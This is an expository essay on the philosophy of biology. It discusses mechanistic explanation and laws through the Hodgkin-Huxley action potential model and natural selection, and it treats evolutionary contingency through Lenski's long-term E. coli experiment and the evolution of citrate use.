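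Darden later called this kind of reasoning forward or backward chaining, in which scientists use a stage they know to infer what must come after or before it. A covering law gives less guidance. The generalization that a given stretch of DNA always leads to a given protein gives scientists no reason to look for a molecule that can carry an amino acid and bond to RNA. But productive continuity doesn't guarantee truth, because Watson's holes had it too. Machamer and colleagues accept that a false description can make a phenomenon intelligible by showing how it might have come about. Only experiments can establish which possible mechanism is the actual one.

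### What a law would add

Machamer and colleagues hold that the traditional notion of a universal law has few, if any, applications in molecular biology and neurobiology. They accept that Ohm's law, which relates electric current to voltage and resistance, describes some of the activities in neurotransmission. But they say that no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA, and biologists still use such binding to explain things. They also make the stronger claim that even when a law describes a regular activity, it adds nothing to the activity's power to produce its effect.

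Philosophers had expected laws to support counterfactuals. Machamer and colleagues give an example that can be explained through a mechanism instead. Suppose a single DNA base were different and the cell made the protein as usual. The cell would copy the altered base into messenger RNA, where a different transfer RNA would bond and bring a different amino acid. This would change the shape of the protein's active site, making it bind more tightly. A biologist who knows these steps can work out the result without a law that links this base to tight binding in all organisms. Machamer and colleagues hold that the regularity is not accidental because the mechanism's activities produce it, and they think this justifies speaking of "some sort of necessity".

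The weak point is the phrase "as usual", which resembles the "other things being equal" clause that Beatty rejected in the case of Mendel's law. Machamer and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions of the sodium channel often imply such a clause, covering temperature, acidity and drugs that affect the channel. They are in a somewhat better position than the defender of Mendel's law, because someone who knows how the channel works can tell what might interfere with it. Acid, for example, can change the charges that move the helix. The list of interfering factors may never be complete, but biologists can use the mechanism to extend it. A critic can still ask whether hydrogen bonds and electrical repulsion are reliable only because laws govern them, as Leuridan later argued about the regularity of mechanisms in general.

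### Rival definitions

Stuart Glennan's 1996 definition of a mechanism already included laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015; since revised by Craver, Tabery and Illari, 2024), he defined the mechanism behind a behaviour as a complex system whose parts produce the behaviour by interacting according to direct causal laws. He wanted to explain causation itself through mechanisms. On his account, one event causes another because a mechanism connects them, and the laws that its parts follow hold because of smaller mechanisms, down to the laws of fundamental physics, which have no mechanism behind them.

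Critics call Glennan's account circular because it explains causes by mechanisms, which already contain causes. Machamer and colleagues objected that, in their examples, biologists rarely have direct causal laws for the activities, and that talk of interactions leaves out how one thing produces a change in another. By 2002 Glennan's definition no longer required strict laws, and instead characterized interactions by generalizations that are invariant in Woodward's sense. His account still differed from that of Machamer and colleagues, which starts from activities.

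William Bechtel and Robert Richardson were more interested in how scientists find mechanisms. Their book *Discovering Complexity* (1993) has a flowchart of the choices scientists make. They first describe the phenomenon, then break it down into simpler functions (decomposition) and look for the parts of the system that perform them (localization). For protein synthesis, the functions include supplying energy, delivering amino acids, ordering them and joining them together. Zamecnik had found where amino acids join, but had not found a part that could order them. Either step can fail, because a system may not divide into separate functions, or a function may be spread over many parts. The flowchart has exits for these cases. What scientists learn about the parts may also lead them to revise their description of the phenomenon.

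Glennan and others have since adopted a "minimal" definition, on which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of entities whose activities and interactions are organized so as to be responsible for it. This definition doesn't require laws or regularity, so it includes mechanisms that work only once. According to the original version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, if Gould was right that the history of life would turn out differently on a rerun, natural selection may be too irregular to count as a mechanism under the earlier definition from 2000. The minimal definition excludes little, and some critics find it trivial. Its defenders answer that it still excludes mere correlations, mathematical proofs and fundamental laws.

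### Which parts belong to a mechanism

A neuron contains many things that play no role in a given phenomenon. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for telling which parts belong to the phenomenon's mechanism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a part inside a system is a component of the mechanism if changing what the part does can change what the whole does, and vice versa.

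Sodium channels pass the test in both directions. Blocking them stops the neuron from releasing neurotransmitter in response to a signal from another neuron, and sending the neuron a signal opens them. Now suppose that the membrane also vibrated slightly whenever neurotransmitter bound to it, with no further effect. A signal would make the membrane vibrate, but stopping the vibration would not stop the release, so the vibration would be only a side effect.

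The microtubules, fine tubes along which neurons transport materials, are a harder case. Destroying them would eventually stop release, but a single release probably leaves them much as they were, so they seem to be background to that event. If we ask instead how a neuron keeps up its supply of neurotransmitter for weeks, they are part of the mechanism. Mechanists generally accept that where a mechanism begins and ends depends on the phenomenon it explains.

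Philosophers have found several problems with the test. Craver himself discussed parts that intuitively belong to a mechanism but fail the test, so passing is at most sufficient for being a part of one. The test also seems to imply that parts and wholes cause each other, which most mechanists deny. Making someone's foot heavier makes their body heavier, but the foot does not cause the body to gain weight, because its weight is part of the body's. For the same reason, nobody can intervene, in Woodward's sense, on the whole with respect to a part. The intervention would have to affect the part only by way of the whole, but nobody can change what a neuron does without changing what some of its parts do.

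Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich responded in 2021 by separating the evidence for a component from the definition of one. They define a component as anything causally between the mechanism's input and its output. On this definition, the experiments test ordinary causal claims, such as that a signal opens the sodium channels and that their opening leads to release. Others have proposed that a component is a non-redundant part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the phenomenon. Philosophers have not settled on one account.

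### Franklin-Hall's criticism

In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that mechanists have said too little about what makes a mechanistic explanation good. She considers why a neuron releases neurotransmitter when its dendrites, the branches that receive signals, are exposed to neurotransmitter. She compares four models that all meet the basic requirement for a mechanistic explanation, which is to describe organized parts that change over time.

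| Model | What it describes | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Receptors, ion channels and vesicles acting in turn | Nothing |
| Vibration | Binding shakes the membrane, and then calcium enters | The shaking does not cause the calcium to enter |
| Quarter-neurons | Four large chunks of the neuron changing state one after another | The chunks are arbitrary |
| Atoms | The motion of every atom under physical laws | The detail is far too fine |

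Mechanists agree that only the first is a good explanation, so they need principles that rule out the others. To exclude the vibration, they can say that explanations must describe causes. But those who understand causes as activities, such as Machamer and James Bogen, deny that any informative general account distinguishes activities from other things that happen, and they leave it to scientists to identify them. Franklin-Hall replies that this gives no reason for rejecting the vibration model except that competent scientists would reject it. Mechanists who borrow Woodward's account do have a reason, since stopping the vibration would make no difference. She considers this perfectly reasonable but not a contribution of their own, so her complaint is about originality and doesn't show that their explanations are defective.

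The quarter-neurons are a harder problem. Craver requires good parts to be detectable by several independent methods, open to manipulation, physiologically plausible and stable in their properties. Franklin-Hall argues that quarter-neurons can meet all four requirements. Mechanists also cannot require the most stable parts available, because those would be the basic particles of physics, and biologists constantly use less stable parts in explanations, such as proteins, which lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity.

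Quarter-neurons also pass the test of mutual manipulability. Stimulating one quarter can make the whole neuron release neurotransmitter, and exposing the neuron to neurotransmitter changes what each quarter does. The 2021 definition doesn't exclude them either, since each quarter lies causally between the input and the output. Mechanists could accept whatever parts scientists recognize, but Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as any group taxonomists call a species.

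Her last objection is about how much detail an explanation should include. Bechtel and other mechanists hold that we should explain a mechanism by its immediate components, and explain those components separately if we need to. But we can't identify the immediate components without first knowing what counts as a component. It is also unclear why we should stop at the immediate components. If describing a neuron's channels improves an explanation, describing the atoms in those channels should improve it further.

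The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the mechanists' answers to such questions, though not as a direct reply to her. To explain what counts as a part, it uses Herbert Simon's idea that many systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that they contain clusters whose members interact more strongly with one another than with anything else. Evolution should favour such systems, because damage to one cluster need not destroy the rest. Explanations that cut across clusters are usually complicated, so scientists have good reason to divide systems along the clusters' boundaries. Simon's idea supports treating a protein as a part, since strong chemical bonds hold it together. It less clearly excludes quarter-neurons, which affect one another mainly where they meet and so might also count as clusters.

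According to the entry, mechanists don't think more detail is always better. A complete description would include everything relevant to the phenomenon and nothing else, and an incomplete one can still explain. So a mechanist can object that the atomic model includes countless facts that make no difference, such as which particular sodium ions enter the cell. The quarter-neuron model leaves out facts that do make a difference. We can't use it to work out what would happen if the fluid outside contained no sodium, but we can use the standard model to do so. This is a better reply than Simon's, but it compares explanations by how many such what-if questions they answer, which is Woodward's idea and applies equally to explanations that don't describe mechanisms.

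The entry also acknowledges that the choice of phenomenon, and to some extent the division into parts, depends on what people want to know, but it maintains that the world's causal structure limits which answers are correct. Franklin-Hall is right that mechanists lack a general rule for identifying good explanations, though Hempel also lacked a satisfactory definition of a lawlike statement.

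## Whether mechanisms can do without laws

Machamer and colleagues held that activities do the explaining, and that a law would add nothing to them. Leuridan (2010), in *Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?*, replied that mechanisms depend on laws after all. He accepts that biology has no strict laws. The laws he has in mind are Mitchell's pragmatic laws, and he stresses that such a law only describes a regularity and doesn't make it happen. He defends four theses:

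1. Mechanisms depend on stable regularities, both in what the whole mechanism does and in what its parts do.
2. There may be stable regularities with no mechanism behind them.
3. A model of a mechanism has to contain pragmatic laws.
4. A pragmatic law need not refer to a mechanism.

The first two theses are about the world and the other two are about our knowledge of it. If all four are true, mechanisms need laws but laws don't need mechanisms. Craver and Kaiser (2013) answer each thesis in *Mechanisms and Laws*.

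### Mechanisms that usually fail or run only once

Leuridan's argument for the first thesis starts from how biologists use mechanisms. Thomas Hunt Morgan and his colleagues worked out the mechanism of heredity mainly from fruit flies in a laboratory, but they wanted it to apply to other species too. It can do so only if it behaves stably. Leuridan therefore limits his claim to stable systems of parts and sets aside one-time chains of events, such as a baseball bouncing off a tree and breaking a window.

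Craver and Kaiser reply that the claim that the whole mechanism behaves regularly is true by definition with this limit and false without it. An epidemiologist who explains how AIDS first came to South Korea, or an archaeologist who explains how people in North America began to grow maize, describes a mechanism that ran once. Other mechanisms run often but usually fail. The machinery that releases neurotransmitter at a synapse, for example, works roughly one time in ten. Craver and Kaiser think something counts as a mechanism because of how it works when it does work, however rarely that is.

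The philosopher James Bogen had already used neurotransmitter release to argue that mechanisms need not be regular. Leuridan answers that a pragmatic law can be statistical, so a low rate of success is still a regularity. A calculation supports Leuridan. If a signal reaches 50 release sites, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of releasing neurotransmitter, the chance that all fail is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At least one site therefore succeeds more than 99% of the time. This explains how a nervous system manages with unreliable parts, but only if the one-in-ten rate is fairly stable.

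Craver and Kaiser complain that Leuridan would call a mechanism regular even if it worked only once in a million times, because one can always state its probability. The complaint is fair, since a claim that allows any probability excludes very little. They think it is more interesting to ask about mechanisms whose success rate changes over time, as one would expect in systems the body regulates.

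In his argument about the parts, Leuridan supposes that every part of a mechanism acts at random, whatever the other parts are doing and whatever it has done before. The mechanism as a whole would then be very unlikely to do anything regular. Craver and Kaiser point out that random events sometimes produce a pattern by chance, and they are right that the argument therefore doesn't show that regular parts are necessary. But they also concede that the parts of the mechanisms biologists typically study do behave regularly, which is most of what Leuridan needs for his claims about biology.

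### Whether causes have to be regular

This disagreement rests on an older one about causation. On a regularity theory, a cause is something that its effect regularly follows, and nothing further connects the two (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation*). In *Regularities and Causality; Generalizations and Causal Explanations*, Bogen (2005) rejects this theory and denies that causal explanations need generalizations. He follows Anscombe in distinguishing causality from regularity. If the wind blew down a tent, it caused the tent to collapse, whether or not winds generally blow down tents.

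Bogen (2008), in *Causally productive activities*, applies this idea to a well-known objection to Hempel. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones regularly takes his wife's pills. It follows that he won't become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Woodward would say that the pills make no difference, because Jones would not become pregnant without them either. Bogen thinks we don't need this counterfactual. The chemicals in the pills work by acting on the ovaries, the uterus and the cervical mucus, and Jones has none of these. A doctor would probably give the same answer, but doctors know what the chemicals do in women because researchers have observed the same effects many times. Bogen accepts that we often learn about causes from such regularities.

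Craver and Kaiser give two further arguments for Bogen's view, without insisting that it is correct. In the first, a world contains only two billiard balls, which collide once and fly apart. They seem to have interacted, although nothing else in that world ever collides. In the second, two neurons, A and B, both connect to a third neuron, C. When either A or B fires alone, C fires half the time, and C never fires by itself. If all three fire, A may have caused C to fire, or B, or both, and we can't tell which from the probabilities.

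The billiard balls are a problem for anyone who thinks causation consists of regularities. They are less of a problem for someone who thinks laws make things happen, because a law can hold in a world where it applies only once. Leuridan can't give this answer because his laws only describe regularities. He replies that he claimed only that stable mechanisms are regular, not that every cause must be. The neurons show that regularities may not settle what happened on one occasion. But neuroscientists would have no reason to suspect A or B if they had not found that each tends to make C fire.

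In *The Case for Regularity in Mechanistic Causal Explanation*, Holly Andersen (2011) defends regularity from the mechanists' side. She keeps it in the definition of a mechanism but distinguishes several kinds, according to where in a mechanism the regularity occurs and how strong it is. She argues that we need regularity to pick out a mechanism from the other causal processes around it, and that scientific explanations depend on generalizations, which only regular mechanisms can support. Because her argument concerns how mechanisms explain more than what causation is, it is compatible with Bogen's view that a single event can have a cause without being part of any pattern.

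Andersen replies to Leuridan in *Mechanisms, Laws, and Regularities*. She accepts that mechanisms involve regularities but denies that this makes them depend on laws. She writes that regularities are "what laws describe and what mechanisms explain". A mechanism contains smaller regularities in its parts, but further mechanisms can explain those. For example, the mechanism by which organisms pass on their genes includes the copying of DNA, which has its own mechanism for copying each pair of bases. Leuridan would reply that a description of any of these regularities is a pragmatic law, so anyone who describes the mechanism is stating laws, whether or not they use the word. He is right on his definition, but the definition also makes his conclusion less surprising.

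### Knowing laws without knowing mechanisms

Leuridan supports his second thesis only by saying that there could be fundamental regularities with no mechanism behind them. Craver and Kaiser agree that this is conceivable. But they add that the world might instead consist of mechanisms within mechanisms without end, or rest on single causal events, as Bogen suggests, and that Leuridan gives no reason to prefer his view. Leuridan also admits that biologists rarely if ever explain anything by citing fundamental laws.

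He has a better example of what laws can do without mechanisms. Ants, bees and wasps all divide labour within a colony, but they evolved this separately and do it in different ways. Genetic differences between workers partly explain who does what, yet fire ants and honeybees differ in how much genetic variation they have. A description of the mechanism in one species will miss what the species have in common. Mechanisms do produce the regularity, so the example doesn't support the second thesis, but it shows why biologists may want a generalization that leaves the mechanisms out. Functional equivalence probably makes such cases common in biology.

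The third thesis is that models must contain pragmatic laws. Leuridan argues that a good model has to represent what the whole mechanism does, its parts, their activities and their organization. If the whole and the parts behave regularly, the model must describe regularities, and so it contains laws. Craver and Kaiser answer that a model can explain without stating anything general. Many textbook diagrams show a single representative mechanism working from beginning to end. Biologists typically describe a mechanism in one strain of one species, such as normal fruit flies, and then note how it varies in mutants and other species, without trying to write a single conditional that covers every variant.

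This describes biology more accurately than a list of conditionals does. But the diagram's generality then depends on its users, who have to judge which other cells or organisms are similar enough for it to apply. Craver and Kaiser accept this when they describe generality as how widely a model applies.

Leuridan supports the fourth thesis by pointing to randomized trials. Researchers randomly assign people to receive either a drug or a placebo. In a large trial, the two groups will probably be similar in every other respect, including ones nobody has thought of, so the researchers can discover that the drug works without knowing how. Leuridan thinks this is important because if we needed to know mechanisms to establish laws, and laws to describe mechanisms, we could never begin.

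Craver and Kaiser reply that researchers still need some knowledge of mechanisms to design the trial. Researchers use placebos, for example, because they know that people may feel better because they expect to. Similarly, a survey of homelessness that picked street addresses at random would mostly reach people with homes. Craver and Kaiser also doubt that laws solve the problem of where to begin, because researchers have to trust the general claim that their method of randomizing works. Still, knowing how a placebo works is very different from knowing how the drug works. Leuridan's fourth thesis survives if it means that we can establish a causal law without knowing the mechanism behind that law. Craver and Kaiser know of no mechanist who denies this.

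### What is left of the dispute

Craver and Kaiser concede that biologists rely on stable generalizations to predict, explain and control things. They borrow from Bogen a list of other uses, including describing phenomena, calculating quantities, designing experiments and extending results to new cases. They think the debate about whether biology has laws "has outlived its usefulness", because the answer depends on what one requires of a law.

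One positive argument for putting mechanisms first concerns the step from one case to the next. A pragmatic law is by definition stable to some degree, so calling Morgan's results a law implies that they extend beyond his laboratory, but doesn't explain why or specify how far. Knowledge of mechanisms can help answer both questions. The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes that scientists compare the mechanism in a laboratory animal with the one in humans at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. If all the effects of a drug pass through one late stage, and that stage is the same in both species, earlier differences may not matter. Biologists can also expect a mechanism that evolved very early to be widespread among living things today. Leuridan recognizes that such knowledge is valuable, but says little about how a researcher without it could tell where a law stops holding.

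Neither side settles why the simplest activities in a mechanism are reliable. Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten, in *Mechanisms, laws and explanation*, discuss mechanisms that give rise to regularities which hold other things being equal, such as the elliptical orbits of the planets. We can treat the sun and a planet as a mechanism for producing an ellipse, but we can derive the ellipse only from a principle about how masses attract each other. On this view, mechanists have replaced laws about whole systems with principles about the parts. Machamer and colleagues would say that attracting is an activity and needs no law behind it. Either way, predicting the orbit requires the equation. Biology has an equation of this kind for the signal that travels along a neuron.

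### The action potential

An action potential is a brief change in the voltage across a neuron's membrane. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of it, based on experiments with the giant axon of the squid. As they put it at the start of Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, they wanted to account for conduction and excitation "in quantitative terms". Their equation for the total current I across the membrane is

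I = C_M dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l).

V is the difference between the membrane's voltage and its resting voltage. The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The other three are the currents carried by potassium ions, by sodium ions, and by other ions that leak through.

| Part of the equation | Meaning | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| C_M dV/dt | Capacitance times the rate at which the voltage changes | Physics of stored charge |
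| V − V_K and V − V_Na | Distance from the voltage at which an ion has no net flow | Nernst equation, from the ion's concentrations |
| Conductance × voltage difference | Current carried by an ion | Ohm's law |
| G_K, G_Na and G_l | Maximum conductance for each current | Measurements on axons |
| n, m and h, with their powers | Share of the maximum conductance available at a given moment | Curves fitted to data |

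The Nernst equation gives the voltage at which electrical attraction balances diffusion. If potassium is twenty times as concentrated inside a cell as outside, that voltage is about −25 × ln 20 = −75 millivolts at 18 °C.

The quantities n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time. The equation for n is dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn, where α and β are rates that depend on the voltage, and m and h have equations of the same form. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the rates and the powers to fit their measurements. The potassium conductance is proportional to n⁴, which makes the potassium current start slowly. If n doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the conductance becomes sixteen times as large.

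Suppose that a patch of membrane has just received a small positive shock and that no current now enters it from outside, so I = 0. The model then gives this sequence:

1. The rise in voltage makes m increase quickly, so the sodium conductance grows.
2. V is below V_Na, so the sodium term is negative. The first term must then be positive to balance it, which means that the voltage rises further and m increases again.
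3. More slowly, h falls, which shuts off the sodium current, and n rises, which increases the potassium current.
4. V is above V_K, so the potassium term is positive and the voltage falls, briefly to below its resting level.

The model also gives the signal's speed along the axon. Hodgkin and Huxley calculated about 19 metres per second for an axon in which they had measured about 21.

In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver argues that Hodgkin and Huxley's equations do not explain the action potential. He compares them to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicts where the planets will appear but doesn't explain why they move. An equation doesn't show what causes what, since the same formula gives a pendulum's period from its length and its length from its period. Above all, the variables n, m and h describe how the conductances change without explaining why. Craver quotes the neuroscientist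 Michael Mauk, who remarks that a table of numbers would have done as well.

Hodgkin and Huxley warned against reading too much into their success. They pictured charged particles moving within the membrane. Sodium could pass only when three of these particles were in the right position and a fourth was not blocking the way. If each of the three is in position with probability m, and the fourth is out of the way with probability h, then sodium can pass with probability m³h. But they wrote that quite different equations would probably have fitted the data equally well. The mechanism remained uncertain for a long time. Between 1965 and 1973, scientists at the annual meetings of the Biophysical Society would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare that it had no mechanistic implications.

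Biochemists later isolated the channels and learned how they open and close. A typical voltage-gated potassium channel has four matching subunits, each with its own voltage sensor, which fits the n⁴ in the equation well. The sodium channel also has four sensors, but its equation uses m³. Craver regards such matches as fortunate accidents.

Marcel Weber (2008) disagrees about what the Hodgkin-Huxley model achieved in 1952, and argues that it meets two of Woodward's conditions for an explanation. It contains invariant generalizations, and it is modular, meaning that we can change one part of the system without changing the others. For example, the poison tetrodotoxin blocks the sodium current. If we represent this by setting G_Na to zero and leaving the potassium term alone, the model correctly predicts no action potential. Weber also defends a version of the claim that biological explanations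 get their force from the laws of physics and chemistry.

Craver and Weber are each right about a different part of the Hodgkin-Huxley model. Given how the conductances change, physical laws explain why the voltage rises, peaks and falls. They also let us work out what would happen if the ion concentrations were different, which a lookup table of past voltages could not do. But the model does not explain why the conductances depend on voltage. The discovery of ion channels added that explanation. Craver allows that the equations, combined with what Hodgkin and Huxley knew about membranes and ions, gave a partial explanation.

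Arnon Levy (2014), in *What Was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, argues that the missing molecular details are not a defect. He thinks the model leaves them out on purpose, to explain the behaviour of the whole cell as the combined result of a great many small events. If a patch of membrane has 10,000 channels, each with a 30% chance of being open, about 3,000 will be open, and chance will rarely change this number by more than a hundred or so. The current therefore depends on the probability, not on whether each channel opens by turning, sliding or bending. Levy's account fits Franklin-Hall's observation that more detail does not always improve an explanation, but it doesn't explain where the probability comes from.

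The example counts against the claim that a law adds nothing to a description of activities. Nobody could work out the shape or speed of an action potential from knowing only that channels open and ions flow in. But the example doesn't give biology a strict law of its own. Ohm's law and the Nernst equation belong to physics and chemistry, and the values of n, m and h depend on channels that evolved and that differ between neurons. The Hardy–Weinberg law depends on evolution in a similar way.

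### Natural selection as a mechanism

Biologists often call natural selection a mechanism of evolution. Robert Skipper and Roberta Millstein argued in *Thinking about Evolutionary Mechanisms* (2005) that it fits neither Machamer and colleagues' definition of a mechanism nor Glennan's. The parts of a synapse have definite places and roles, but the members of a population can be almost anywhere and still undergo selection. It is also hard to say which activities lead from each stage of selection to the next without a gap. And because selection is probabilistic, the same conditions can produce different changes. Skipper and Millstein concluded that mechanists needed a better account of what a mechanism is, not that selection isn't a mechanism.

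The definitions fit some actual cases only partly. In 1977 a drought on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major killed most of the medium ground finches. The birds soon ate most of the small seeds. Birds with deeper beaks could crack the large, hard seeds that were left, so they were more likely to survive, and their offspring inherited deeper beaks. We can name the entities (birds, beaks and seeds) and the activities (cracking, eating, starving and breeding). But the birds did not have to be in any particular arrangement, and some with deep beaks died anyway.

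D. Benjamin Barros (2008) replied in *Natural Selection as a Mechanism* that a mechanism can be probabilistic, and Andersen cites him for the point that regularity can be statistical. Barros also describes selection at two levels. At the level of individuals, a trait affects how an organism copes with its environment, and so changes its chances of surviving and reproducing. At the level of the population, the trait becomes more or less common as a result. This account answers the objection about probability well, since neurotransmitter release is at least as unreliable as the survival of a well-adapted finch. It also gives selection some organization, though in stages and levels rather than in space.

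Joyce Havstad (2011), in *Problems for Natural Selection as a Mechanism*, objected that natural selection takes too many forms to be characterized as a mechanism. A description that covers finches, bacteria and orchids can't specify which entities take part or what they do. It has to use terms as general as "a trait" and "a feature of the environment", which makes it unclear whether it describes a mechanism and whether it applies only to natural selection. The minimal definition of a mechanism would include selection, but it also includes nearly everything else.

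Mechanists have also mostly been interested in constitutive explanations, which break a capacity down into parts whose organized activities produce it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes these from etiological explanations, which tell how a capacity came to exist. The synapse and the action potential call for constitutive explanations. Explanations by natural selection are etiological, because they tell how organisms came to have their traits.

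Outside molecular biology and neurobiology, the mechanist account works best for particular episodes, such as the drought on Daphne Major, where biologists can describe what the organisms did and what happened to them. It explains much less about selection in general. Biologists can apply the same equations to finches and bacteria because the equations include only fitness, inheritance and the frequency of each type, and omit the parts and activities a mechanist would want to describe.

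## How repeatable evolution is

Beatty's argument relies on strong contingency, the claim that the same starting point under the same selection pressures can lead to different outcomes. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined testing such a claim by rewinding the tape of life to some point in the distant past, erasing everything that happened afterwards and letting it run again. He doubted that anything like humans would evolve a second time, but regretted that the experiment was impossible. Biologists have since run small versions of it many times, as Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) describe in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*.

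### What a replay would show

Gould never defined contingency, and he described replaying the tape of life inconsistently. Sometimes the tape restarts from exactly the same conditions, and sometimes with a slight change at the start. In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), Beatty separates the two ideas behind these descriptions. The first is unpredictability, which amounts to strong contingency: earlier events do not determine the outcome. The second is causal dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on earlier events, so different ancestors lead to different outcomes even in the same environment.

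Gould illustrated evolution's unpredictability with the animals of the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. A great variety of animals appeared then, but only a few lineages survived, possibly including *Pikaia*, which may be an ancestor of the vertebrates. If these lineages survived because they were better adapted than the rest, they would survive in every replay of evolution. But if extinction was more like a lottery among equally well-adapted animals, as Gould believed, a replay might leave different survivors and no humans.

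Beatty explains causal dependence using the example of a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, so its position doesn't show where it started. Gould held that evolution is not like this, because an organism's ancestry limits the variations that selection can work with. Whales and fish both lack legs, and legs would not help them. But whales descend from four-legged animals and still have small remnants of a pelvis.

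Both versions can be true of the same outcome. In that case, its earlier history would be necessary for it but not sufficient. The two versions also require different experiments.

| Experiment | If selection settles the outcome | If the outcome is contingent |
|---|---|---|
| Identical populations evolve under identical conditions | They end up alike | They diverge |
| One population restarts from several points in its past | A trait evolves equally readily from each point | It evolves more readily from some points than from others |
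| Populations with different histories move to the same new conditions | Their differences disappear | Some differences remain |

Beatty should expect the results in the last column. Anyone who thinks few good designs are available to evolution, as Kauffman's arguments suggest, should expect those in the middle column. Sober's defence of laws doesn't depend on the result, because he looks for a law behind whichever outcome evolves.

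### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Each population lives in its own flask on a small amount of glucose. Every day the researchers move a hundredth of each population to fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold. This takes about 6.6 doublings, so the bacteria go through some 2,400 generations a year. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample of each population, which they can revive later.

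According to the 2018 review by Blount and colleagues, the twelve populations had changed in many of the same ways after more than 65,000 generations. All had become much fitter in their medium, and they grew faster and had larger cells than their ancestor. They had often acquired beneficial mutations in the same genes, but rarely the same change in the DNA. Half had evolved much higher mutation rates. Small differences in fitness persisted, and the populations differed considerably when the researchers gave them other kinds of food.

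So whether evolution repeated itself in these flasks depends on how finely we describe the outcome. It did in fitness and cell size, partly in the genes involved, and mostly not in particular mutations. The review finds a similar pattern in other laboratory experiments. It surveys 51 studies of 17 species, chosen for their variety, so we can't use it to estimate how often evolution repeats itself in general. Populations mostly responded to the same conditions in broadly the same way, but they differed more in other traits than in fitness, and most in their genes.

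Biologists often explain such results with the metaphor of an adaptive landscape, in which similar genetic make-ups lie close together and height represents fitness. Selection tends to push a population uphill. If there is only one peak, every population should eventually reach it, but if there are several, chance mutations can send identical populations up different ones. A population on a low peak may then be unable to reach a higher one without first becoming less fit. Biologists mostly learn the shape of a landscape from the experiments they want to explain, so the metaphor explains less than it seems to.

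### Growth on citrate

The medium in the flasks also contains citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and biologists have long used this inability to identify the species. It has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but it doesn't switch the gene on with oxygen present. In January 2003 one of the twelve flasks turned unusually cloudy. The researchers suspected contamination and restarted the population from a frozen sample, but the flask became cloudy again because some of the bacteria were growing on citrate. Their ancestors had begun to do so by about generation 31,500.

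The trait might have required one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time in any flask. Or the mutation might have been useful, or even possible, only after earlier mutations that this population happened to have. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* by restarting the population from its frozen samples. If the trait needed only one rare mutation, bacteria from every period should have been equally likely to evolve it.

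In several experiments, Blount and colleagues revived clones from 16 points in the population's history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. They tested about 40 trillion cells in all, according to National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution*, and found only a handful of mutants that could grow on citrate. None appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor or 9 trillion cells from clones of the first 15,000 generations. All the mutants came from clones of generation 20,000 or later. The researchers concluded that at least one mutation before generation 20,000 had made the trait easier to evolve.

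Later work explains part of this history. The decisive change was a duplication that placed a copy of *citT* next to DNA that is active when oxygen is present. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that using citrate would have slightly benefited even the original ancestor. But any bacteria that did so would have lost out to relatives rapidly adapting to glucose. That adaptation then made the trait harmful. It became useful again after further mutations, some of which seem to have helped the bacteria feed on acetate, a waste product of glucose metabolism. By then large improvements had become rare, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

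Once the bacteria had evolved the ability to use citrate, their evolution became more repeatable again. In *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, the same research group founded new populations from citrate users and found that they acquired many parallel mutations over 2,500 generations.

### Whether the citrate result depends on the conditions

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) objected in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* that citrate use took so long to evolve only because of how Lenski ran his experiment. They gave bacteria citrate as their main or only source of carbon and obtained 46 independent mutants, the earliest within about 12 generations. The mutants had the same kinds of mutation as the bacteria in Lenski's flask. In another test, they followed Lenski's procedure but moved the bacteria to fresh medium every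 week instead of every day. Citrate users appeared after one or two transfers, apparently because the bacteria spent longer with citrate after the glucose had run out.

Minnich and Hovde (2025) restate the objection in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*. They add that Lenski's starting strain, B, has a defect in another gene. When the *citT* protein brings in citrate, it expels a smaller molecule such as succinate, which strain B, unlike the common laboratory strain K-12, can't take back up without a further mutation. Minnich and Hovde estimate that about one cell in 10¹⁴ would acquire both of the changes that strain B needs, and that about 10¹⁴ cells had lived by the time the trait appeared. If so, the rarity of these changes is enough to explain why the trait took so long to appear. They think all twelve populations would probably have evolved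 it quickly if Lenski had started with K-12.

Lenski and others have replied that these experiments are irrelevant to how the trait arose in the flask. This is a good defence of strong contingency, which is a claim about what happens under the same selection pressures, because the critics changed the pressures. Waiting alone also would not explain why later clones evolved the trait more readily than earlier ones. That makes sense only if the later clones already had something that helped, which would mean the outcome depended on the population's history.

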